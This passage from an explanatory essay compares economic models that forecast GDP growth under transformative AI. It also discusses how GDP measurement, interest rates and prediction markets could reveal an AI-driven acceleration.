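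AI could therefore take over much office work in the early 2030s and most physical work five to fifteen years later. Growth would rise as AI took over office work, slow as that work became cheap, and rise again as robots took over physical work. The second rise would probably be larger, because physical work would by then account for most spending. Much of that rise could happen between 2036 and 2044, a period for which the economists' survey collected no growth forecasts.

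## Models that trace output year by year

The picture of one burst of growth from office work and a larger one from robots is incomplete without estimates of their size. Several economists have built models that combine automation, weak links and investment to project growth year by year. For AI that transforms the economy, their growth rates range from under 5 percent a year to about 30 percent. Most of the spread comes from how fast AI takes over work and how much of its output the economy invests in more machines.

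### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* by Korinek and colleagues in September 2026. In their model, US output grows 2 percent a year without AI. AI raises output by an amount that depends on five inputs: the share of people's tasks that AI affects, the share of that work that firms do with AI, the productivity gain when they do, how often AI works alone instead of helping a worker, and how many new tasks for people appear as AI automates old ones. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 throughout.

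The table gives the inputs and results for January 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Output above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
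| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, AI does 12 percent of people's work (0.30 × 0.40). Labor earns 60 percent of income, and a gain of 57 percent is 0.45 in logarithms, so total factor productivity rises about 3 percent (0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032). Output rises much more because firms also build machines to run the AI, which leaves the capital stock 14 percent larger than it would have been. Even in this scenario, output grows faster than it did in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom, when it rose 4.7 percent.

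In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, which includes management, professional, sales and office jobs. Nearly 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed because they can't change occupations quickly. Wages end up 11.5 percent lower in cognitive jobs than they would be without AI, and 34 percent higher in all other jobs. Total labor income hardly changes, so nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

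The 15.4 percent is growth during 2029 alone. From the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, output grows an average of about 7.9 percent a year in the extreme scenario, 3.6 percent in the substantial one and 2.3 percent in the modest one. For the same five years, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast 3.3 percent a year in the rapid scenario. Their forecast puts output in January 2030 about 6.5 percent above the path without AI, a little less than in the substantial scenario. With the substantial scenario's other inputs, AI would then be doing about 9 percent of people's work to produce that much output.

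The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. All start from the same point in mid-2026, when AI affects an estimated 14 percent of tasks and firms use it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of the total. AI then spreads along S-curves, and in the three scenarios it does 2.2, 3.9 and 7.5 percent of people's work at the start of 2028, and 4, 12 and 30 percent two years later. Ordinary growth in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence against the extreme scenario.

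Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but they asked 10,980 American adults about the model's inputs. The median respondent expected AI to match professionals at six of eight listed tasks by 2030, and expected people to use it for only 40 percent of what it could do. Running each person's answers through the model gives median growth of 5.3 percent, with the middle half of respondents between 3 and 10 percent. Most of these people were never asked to think about GDP, so the growth they would forecast may differ from the growth their beliefs about AI imply.

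### What the extreme scenario omits, and what it takes for granted

Even the extreme scenario describes less capable AI than the rapid scenario. It includes no advances in robotics, so plumbers, drivers and builders work as they do now, and AI can never affect more than about 62 percent of people's work. This omission is the main reason Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. The extreme scenario's date is also eleven months earlier than the rapid scenario's, so it could be a stage on the way to the rapid scenario.

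AI also does little for research in the model. Research spending is a share of GDP, so a larger economy funds more of it, but new ideas accumulate slowly. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI. Better AI never speeds up work on AI, because the model's inputs fix AI progress in advance. Korinek and colleagues call the result a likely lower bound. Korinek also co-wrote the 2026 paper with Davidson in which automated research leads to a singularity within six years. The weak effect here therefore comes from this model's design and isn't a general finding about research.

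The extreme scenario, however, needs a capital stock 56 percent larger than on the path without AI. Capital is worth about three and a half years of output, so the additional capital would be worth about two years of GDP. Building it in three and a half years would take more than half of GDP every year, on top of normal investment. By comparison, the four big American technology companies plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, about 2.4 percent of US GDP.

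Korinek and colleagues defend a strong investment response by arguing that the machines would mostly be computers, which world markets can finance and builders can install within a year or two. With a response a third as strong, they find that output in 2030 is 21 percent above the path without AI, rather than 32 percent. Their model treats chips like any other capital, so it misses the falling price of computing, which would make the investment cheaper. But unless that price falls very fast, 15 percent growth in 2029 looks too high for the amount of AI the scenario describes.

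The paper comes from Anthropic, which gains if people believe its product will transform the economy. The paper's estimate of how much work AI affects today also comes from records of how people use Anthropic's model, Claude. The paper includes the standard disclaimer that the views are the researchers' own. Bias would matter most in the inputs for 2030, which are assumptions rather than estimates, but anyone can change them in an online version of the model.

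### Full automation in twenty years

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. The maximum complexity that machines can handle grows exponentially, so they eventually do every human task if the complexity of those tasks has a limit. This takes 20 years in the main scenario and five in a more aggressive one, the ends of a range that the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. The elasticity between tasks is again 0.5.

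Once machines can do everything, growth settles at 18 percent a year in the main scenario. Each unit of capital yields 0.5 units of output a year, of which 0.1 replaces worn-out capital. Households value next year's consumption 4 percent less than this year's, and the parameter for their dislike of uneven consumption is 2. Long-run growth is therefore (0.5 − 0.1 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.18. This formula does not include the time automation takes, so reaching full automation in five years makes growth take off sooner but does not raise its final rate.

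Growth reaches 18 percent only if households save 56 percent of output, a very high share, according to the earlier formula for an economy that can build its workers (0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.18). In the model they choose to save this much because the return on saving is so high. If they saved 25 percent, growth under full automation would be only 2.5 percent.

Korinek and Suh also simulate a large wave of automation that stops short of the hardest tasks. Wages collapse at first because machines take over work faster than the economy can accumulate capital. Around the ninth year, enough capital has accumulated to make human labor scarce again, and wages recover. In another variant, minerals or other fixed resources account for 10 percent of output, and growth eventually stops. But with their main numbers, that would happen only after capital had grown more than 300,000-fold, so the limit on resources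 would hardly affect the first decades.

### Epoch AI's planner

Epoch AI describes its model of the world economy in *GATE* (2025). An imaginary planner decides each year how much output people consume and how much goes to chips, AI research and other capital. More computing power lets AI do more tasks and supplies more digital workers for each task. The tasks left to people limit output because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. Expanding the capital stock quickly costs more than expanding it slowly.

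Under the default settings, growth reaches 30 percent by 2035. Cunningham also quotes results in which growth can exceed 20 percent a year with only 30 percent of tasks automated. Another figure, 12 percent growth with 40 percent of tasks automated, presumably reflects more cautious settings.

Much of this comes from the planner, which is assumed to know the future and capture every benefit of its investments, as no company can. For this planner, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was about $25 trillion, roughly sixty times what the four American technology giants spent on all their capital projects that year. Users can make the planner uncertain about AI progress or have it undervalue research, and either change reduces investment. Erdil expects such growth to arrive later than the model forecasts and has pointed to uncertainty about the model itself.

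Some of *GATE*'s assumptions lower growth instead. It assumes that technology outside AI never improves and that AI research improves only chips and AI software, so AI makes no discoveries in medicine or materials. It also assumes that training only helps AI take over tasks that people already do, so AI trained far beyond human ability would add nothing. Yet the adjacent-years argument suggests that such AI would follow soon after 2030.

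### RAND's tools and agents

RAND, a policy research organization, published a model with slower growth, even though its AI can replace people completely. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two worlds from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people. In Agent World, AI agents substitute for people in both production and research, and each agent does the work of one to ten people. Many of the inputs are guesses, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations of them.

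Output grows 1.8 percent a year without AI and 2.0 percent in Tool World. In Agent World it grows 5.8 percent on average, but the median is 4.6 percent because a few runs with explosive growth raise the average. By 2045, Agent World's output is on average 3.7 times what it would be without AI. In about 2 percent of runs, Agent World grows more slowly than Tool World, usually because computing power is scarce and the agents are inefficient.

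Most of the variation between runs comes from two inputs. One is the number of AI workers that a given amount of computing power can support, which varies by a factor of a thousand. The other is the share of GDP spent on computing, which varies from 0.3 to 10 percent. This share is far below what the planner in *GATE* would choose, which is probably the main reason for the lower growth rates.

The effect of agent researchers on growth depends heavily on their share of the research workforce. Where agents make up more than 90 percent of researchers, growth by 2045 is more than 15 percentage points higher in Agent World than in Tool World, but a share of 10 to 50 percent adds little. Sytsma also varies the exponent that sets how much harder ideas become to find as agents take over research. Changing it by 0.01 changes growth by nearly one percentage point a year in the middle of the range,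 and by up to three at the ends. The exponent can't be measured that precisely because the research workforce it describes doesn't exist yet.

### The assumptions compared

| Model | Speed of automation | Elasticity | Adoption delay | Research feedback | Capital supply | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | AI does 30% of people's work by 2030, none of it physical | 0.5 between tasks | Firms use AI for 60% of the work it affects | Very weak | Rises 3% for each 1% rise in the rental price of capital | 15.4% in 2029 |
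| *GATE* | Most tasks within two decades | Below 1 between tasks | None, but fast building costs more | Chips and AI software only | Chosen by an all-knowing planner | 30% by 2035 (world) |
| Korinek and Suh, main scenario | All tasks within 20 years | 0.5 between tasks | None | None | Households end up saving 56% of output | 18% after full automation |
| Sytsma, Agent World | AI can do any job, limited by computing power | AI replaces people perfectly | None | Strong if agents do most research | 20–30% of output, and 0.3–10% for computing | Median 4.6%, mean 5.8% |
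| Sytsma, Tool World | AI never replaces people | Not applicable | None | Tools help human researchers | As in Agent World | 2.0% |

In the Anthropic Institute's model, the most important input is the amount of work AI does. The paper gives an exact solution for an economy without extra unemployment, in which the "substantial" scenario raises output by 8.9 percent. A reader can then move the inputs to their extreme values one at a time.

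| Input moved to its extreme value | Output above the path without AI |
|---|---|
| None (substantial scenario) | 8.9% |
| AI works alone more often | 9.8% |
| No new tasks for people | 10.9% |
| Larger gain on each task | 11.1% |
| Firms use AI for more of the work it affects | 13.8% |
| AI affects more tasks | 15.5% |
| AI affects more tasks and firms use it more | 25% |

Making AI much better at the tasks it already does adds little to output, because the other tasks limit output. How quickly cognitive wages fall also has little effect. With perfectly flexible wages, output in the extreme scenario is 36.6 percent above the path without AI instead of 32.4 percent, but cognitive wages fall by 42 percent.

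Once AI can do everything, the models no longer differ in the speed of automation, and investment matters most. Growth then depends on the share of output invested in new machines and on how much work each machine does. Households in Korinek and Suh's model save more than half their income, and the planner in *GATE* spends trillions in advance. In Sytsma's model, investment stays near its historical share of output, and growth is typically about 5 percent.

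The models are less independent than the table suggests. Korinek is a co-author of two of them, and Sytsma adapted the production side of the RAND model from Korinek and Suh. All of them treat adoption simply and leave out catastrophes, and three have no real delay between AI being able to do a job and firms giving it the job.

### Inputs that give 3.5 percent

In Korinek and Suh's "business as usual" scenario, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and output per person grows 2 percent a year (0.01 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.02). With automation at 1.5 percent a year, the same formula gives 3 percent growth per person. If the US population also grows half a percent a year, total growth is 3.5 percent, which matches the economists' forecast for the late 2040s.

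At that pace, people would still be doing about three quarters of their present tasks after 20 years (0.985^20 ≈ 0.74). Jones and Tonetti estimated that firms have automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks a year since 1950. So the economists' forecast, although it assumes that AI surpasses the best workers, is consistent with machines taking over work no faster than in the past. With an elasticity of 0.3, matching the forecast would require automating 2.1 percent of the remaining tasks a year, slightly faster than the historical rate.

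Full automation can also give 3.5 percent growth in Korinek and Suh's model if households save 27 percent of output instead of 56 percent (0.27 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.035). But wages also collapse in the model as machines take over, while the economists expect 55 percent of adults to be in the labor force in 2050, so their answers fit slow automation much better.

Growth under full automation also depends heavily on how much output capital yields. If a unit of capital yielded 1 unit of output a year instead of 0.5, the same saving rate of 27 percent would bring growth of 17 percent. The yield could be that high if AI workers and robots are cheap enough, but neither Korinek and Suh nor the surveyed economists had good evidence on what these machines will cost. Someone who accepts that AI will surpass humans at nearly everything by 2030 and still forecasts 3.5 percent growth has to expect either that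 firms will leave most work to people for decades or that the machines will be expensive.

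## What GDP and asset prices can show

Measured growth could also stay near 3.5 percent even if machines become cheap and capable, because of how statisticians compute it. Real GDP growth is a weighted average of growth in the output of different products, and products that AI makes abundant can lose weight in that average almost as fast as their output grows.

### How statisticians weight growth

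Haircuts and software have no common unit, so statisticians average their growth rates, weighting each product by its share of spending. Because these shares change as prices change, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, uses chain-weighting, which compares each period only with the one before and links the results. For each pair of periods, the BEA measures growth once at the earlier prices and once at the later prices, then takes the geometric average.

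Suppose an economy makes 5 units of AI services and 95 units of everything else, all at $1 each. Every year, the output of AI services triples and their price falls 90 percent, while output of everything else grows 2 percent at a constant price.

| Year | Units of AI services | Price per unit | Share of spending | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | $1 | 5% | – |
| 1 | 15 | $0.10 | 1.5% | 7.4% |
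| 2 | 45 | $0.01 | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 135 | $0.001 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 405 | $0.0001 | 0.04% | 2.1% |

In the first year, output rises 11.9 percent at the old prices and 3.0 percent at the new ones, for an average of 7.4 percent. By the fourth year, AI services add almost nothing to growth, although their output is still tripling.

Over the four years, chained real GDP rises 16.5 percent. Output would be five times as large at year 0 prices but only 8.3 percent larger at year 4 prices. John Wentworth's essay *What do GDP growth curves really mean* argues that real GDP growth mostly tracks the goods that technology has not revolutionized. That is nearly true when output is valued at the latest prices. Chained GDP also counts the gains from AI services while they were still expensive, which are about half of the growth in this example.

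Real AI differs from the example because people spend more on it each year, so its weight is growing. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that the price of using AI of a given quality fell about 94 percent a year, while US spending on AI computing grew more than 140 percent in both 2024 and 2025. But firms buy much of their AI to make other things, and statisticians count those purchases only through what the firms sell. If all the quality gains had passed into final products, they would have added about 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey call this an upper bound and do not think the error is yet large enough to change the headline figures much.

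### New goods after full automation

Baumol's effect slows growth when some work resists automation. The economist Philip Trammell argues that growth could slow even if machines did everything, because they would also make new things. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) gives the example of an economy that produces only food, with output growing 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of concerts grows 1 percent a year. People can eat only so much, so they spend a growing share of their money on concerts, and growth falls from 5 percent toward 1. Everyone is still better off than they would have been without music.

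Output of new goods might grow more slowly than output of old ones, because researchers have to divide their effort among more products and producers may learn more slowly while a product is expensive and they make little of it. Full automation would speed up the production of existing goods and probably the invention of new ones. In theory, it could raise or lower GDP growth, because output of the new goods could grow faster or slower than average.

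More of the same goods is a poor substitute for new ones. In an interview on Epoch AI's podcast, Trammell imagined an economy whose only product is horses. People there would be worse off than a middle-class American today no matter how many horses they had, yet real GDP would rise without limit as the number of horses grew. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) gives the example of the banker Nathan Rothschild, who died of an infection in 1836 despite his enormous wealth.

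People still want far more of what already exists, including better housing, health care and travel. New goods could hold growth down only if they took nearly all spending. If old goods grew 50 percent a year and new ones 1 percent, total growth would stay at 3.5 percent only if people spent about 95 percent of their money on the new ones (0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 1 ≈ 3.5). Robots that can build more robots would also have to be unable to expand the supply of new goods quickly. Both conditions might hold after output had grown many times over, but it is hard to believe they would in the early 2030s.

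Trammell does not use the argument to predict ordinary growth. He gives a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human contact, permanently limits GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. If machines do automate everything, he thinks peak growth could be slower than today's or millions of times faster. In support of the high figure, he notes that an octopus can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, so fast reproduction is physically possible. His median is a peak about ten times today's growth rate, close to the threshold for explosive growth. But he thinks slow adoption and regulation could plausibly delay such growth by two or three decades.

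### A machine economy beside the human one

Anton Korinek's *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of Tom Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth, describes another way technology could advance much faster than human GDP. Korinek imagines people on one island selling oil to AIs on another, whose technology doubles every year. The AIs sell people amazing services, but these make up only a small part of what people buy, and the AIs' demand makes energy more expensive for everyone. Human GDP rises modestly while AI GDP nearly doubles each year, and this can go on indefinitely. Korinek called an AI takeoff with a relatively stagnant human economy one of his central scenarios.

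Korinek and McKelvey have since estimated the size of the AI island. They add up the value of AI services and of the computing used to develop models, then subtract the cost of electricity and labor bought from people. The total was about $42 billion in 2023, $102 billion in 2024 and $251 billion in 2025, about equal to the revenue of US passenger airlines. After adjusting for quality, they find growth of about 2,600 percent a year.

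That figure depends on equating quality with benchmark scores, and AI does worse on messy work than on benchmarks. It also depends on the assumption that companies split their computing equally between running models and developing them. The figure for growth in dollar terms, about 145 percent a year, is more reliable.

The two islands would probably not stay so separate in the rapid scenario, because robots that can fix plumbing and run kitchens would supply much of what people buy. People or their companies would presumably own most of the machines, and new robots and data centers count as investment, which is part of GDP. If machines built more machines, GDP would therefore grow very fast, even if the owners consumed little of the output. Korinek's scenario fits better if AIs use most of the resources for their own purposes and pay people mainly for energy and land.

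Some of AI's benefits never enter GDP because nobody pays for them. Statisticians count a meal that a restaurant cooks but not one that a family cooks at home. If a household bought a robot that did 20 hours of housework a week, statisticians would count the purchase but not the housework, which would be worth $15,600 a year at $15 an hour. If a family asked a free chatbot for tax advice instead of paying an accountant $300, the measured output of accountants would fall, but the family would have the advice and $300 to spend on something else. Thirteen of the fourteen forecasts in Cunningham's list do not discuss gains of this kind.

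Researchers who looked for gains from the internet that GDP misses found them too small to explain the slowdown in productivity growth since the mid-2000s. Korinek and McKelvey accept this but point out that those gains depended on human time and attention, which AI may not need. The gains that GDP misses could therefore become much larger.

### The latest figures

US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Output rose 1.1 percent over the quarter. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the upward revision from an earlier estimate of 3.4 percent to consumer spending, software and the construction of AI infrastructure. Growth may slow, since *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026)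 cites estimates of 2.9 percent for the current quarter.

IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) reports that part of the revision came from software investment, which BEA raised mainly because of revised data on producer prices. Statistics on AI will depend more and more on such adjustments, since measured output grows faster when measured prices fall faster.

Output per hour worked in nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the whole year it grew 2.4 percent, close to the 2.2 percent average since 1947. The bureau's November estimate for the year was 2.1 percent. Output per hour rose 5.0 percent over the year in nonfinancial corporations but fell 0.1 percent in manufacturing.

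Workers' pay and benefits were 52.7 percent of nonfarm business output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. AI that replaced workers would lower this share, but the share has been falling since about 2000, long before chatbots. It also falls in unusually profitable quarters, and corporate profits per unit of output were 18.7 percent higher than a year earlier.

Most of AI's visible effect on GDP so far comes from building data centers, not from what AI produces in them. If a company spends $100 million on a data center and $60 million of that goes to imported equipment, GDP rises by $40 million, because statisticians subtract imports from total spending. Niu (2026), reporting for the Chinese news service Cailian Press, writes that net exports took 3.2 points off third-quarter growth and links this to the chips and servers that American companies buy from Asia and Mexico. Subtracting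 imports mostly removes foreign production that investment figures had included, so it does not mean that imports reduced American output.

Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. The four largest technology companies plan to spend up to $330 billion more this year than in 2025, or about 1.1 percent of US GDP. If they spent it all in the United States and imported half of what they bought, it would add about 0.5 points to growth. If they spent the same total again in 2027, that spending would add nothing to growth that year. Growth from AI's output would last longer, because the data centers would keep producing after construction ended. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that customers paid about $164 billion for AI services in 2025, or about 0.5 percent of GDP. Even if that tripled in a year, most of it would replace or feed into other production.

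### Interest rates as a forecast

GDP measures past output, but bond prices depend on what investors expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that investors who expected AI to bring explosive growth would push up long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and companies that expect huge returns want to borrow. Expecting a catastrophe would also raise rates, because people who think they may die soon have less reason to save.

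The standard formula is

*r* = *ρ* + *θ* × *g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and *ρ* is how much people prefer spending now to spending next year. *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1 percent and *θ* is 1, the real interest rate is 3 percent when consumption per person grows 2 percent a year, and 15 percent when it grows 14 percent a year.

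The test is much weaker than it looks because investors don't know which future they will get. Suppose they expect one of those two growth rates to last 30 years. A bond that pays $1 after 30 years is worth 41 cents if the rate is 3 percent and 1.5 cents if it is 15 percent. Its price is the average of these two values, weighted by how likely investors think each rate is.

| Chance of 14 percent growth | Price of the bond | 30-year real yield |
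|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41 cents | 3.0% |
| 10% | 37 cents | 3.3% |
| 25% | 31 cents | 4.0% |
| 50% | 21 cents | 5.3% |
| 90% | 5 cents | 10.2% |

Investors could therefore give explosive growth a 10 percent chance and raise the yield by only about a third of a percentage point. Budget deficits or a change in central bank policy can easily move yields by more than that.

Inflation-protected 30-year Treasury bonds yielded about 2.5 percent at the end of 2025. That yield suggests most investors don't expect explosive growth within 30 years, though they could still give it a 10 or even 20 percent chance. Ordinary ten-year yields fell 0.4 percentage points in 2025, according to the White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026), although AI was improving faster than in 2024. Brown mentions higher borrowing costs in 2026, but consumer prices rose 3.8 percent over the year to October,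 so some of the increase probably compensates lenders for inflation.

Bond yields may also not reflect what a few investors know. If people who expect explosive growth control 1 percent of the money in the bond market, their trades will hardly move yields. Betting against bonds is also risky. Someone who bet against ten-year Treasuries at the start of 2025 would have lost roughly 3 percent from the fall in yields, plus the interest they had to pay. An investor who correctly expects explosive growth in 2035 can run out of money by 2028. Even if the bet pays off, it does so when everyone is rich and extra money is worth least.

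Chow, Halperin and Mazlish make the good point that an investor betting on explosive growth can profit before it arrives, as soon as other investors change their minds. But that could also take years, and the argument does not help if few people with money take explosive growth seriously. Low yields are therefore better evidence of what investors believe than of what will happen.

The link between growth and interest rates could also weaken. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which lowers rates. Trammell's new goods could weaken the link too. If people expect to be able to buy something like a cure for aging in 2040, a dollar saved for that year keeps its value to them even if they are much richer by then. On the other hand, Korinek and McKelvey expect rates to rise as AI companies compete for electricity, equipment and skilled workers. A building boom could therefore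 raise rates even if it never led to explosive growth.

Prediction markets are a worse guide to the 2030s than bonds. Suppose a contract pays $1 if US output grows 15 percent in any year before 2036. To a trader who thinks the chance is 20 percent and can earn 4 percent a year elsewhere, the contract is worth only about 14 cents, because the money is tied up for nine years. It is worth even less if an extra dollar matters less to the trader in a booming economy. The price would therefore understate the probability. Users of forecasting sites such as Metaculus do not stake money, which avoids this problem but gives them less to lose by being wrong. Metaculus's 57 percent chance of explosive growth is conditional on human-level AI and dates from 2024.

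### What to watch from 2027 to 2029

Growth figures through 2029 can show a jump but cannot distinguish steady growth of 2.5 percent from steady growth of 3.5 percent. If yearly productivity growth typically strays 1.5 percentage points from its trend, it takes about nine years of data to be confident that the trend has risen by one point, while a rise of 10 points would be obvious within a year.

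The figures in the table's last two columns are rough judgments. The jump column describes an economy in which output is already accelerating by 2029.

| Measure | Latest figure | Steady path in 2029 | Jump path in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, over a full year | 2.4% | 2–3.5% | Above 5% |
| Workers' share of nonfarm business output | 52.7% | 50–53% | Below 48% |
| Spending on AI services, share of GDP | 0.5% (2025) | 1–3% | Above 5% |
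| Price of AI of a given quality | Falling about 94% a year | Still falling fast | Falling slowly or rising |
| 30-year real interest rate | About 2.5% (end of 2025) | 2–3.5% | Above 5% |

The price of AI may be the most informative of these. AI companies now compete mainly with one another, so prices fall almost as fast as quality improves. Korinek and McKelvey expect this to change once AI can replace workers across the economy, because firms will then compare its price with wages. A company that would pay a person $50 an hour for a job will pay far more than today's AI prices for an AI that can do it, at least while computing power is scarce. Prices could then stop falling while output kept rising, and AI's share of spending would grow, whereas it shrinks in the two-good example. GDP growth could rise abruptly.

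Workers' share of output could also fall quickly. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, labor income hardly changes while output ends up about a third larger than it would have been. That would reduce today's share of 52.7 percent to about 40 percent. But a falling share alone would be weak evidence, because weaker competition between firms could also lower it by raising profits.

Growth in output excluding new data centers would be better evidence of AI's contribution than total GDP growth. If AI companies cut construction in 2028 and productivity still grew 5 percent, AI's own output would be the likely reason. If productivity slowed as soon as construction did, the boom would have come mostly from construction.

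All the output figures for 2029 might look normal even if a jump begins in 2031. Robot production would be a better early sign, because physical work makes up much of the economy and factories take years to expand. If manufacturers are making hundreds of thousands of general-purpose robots in 2029 and doubling production every year, a jump in the mid-2030s is possible. If they are still making a few thousand, most physical work would go on as before for years, even if AI surpassed people at nearly everything in 2030.
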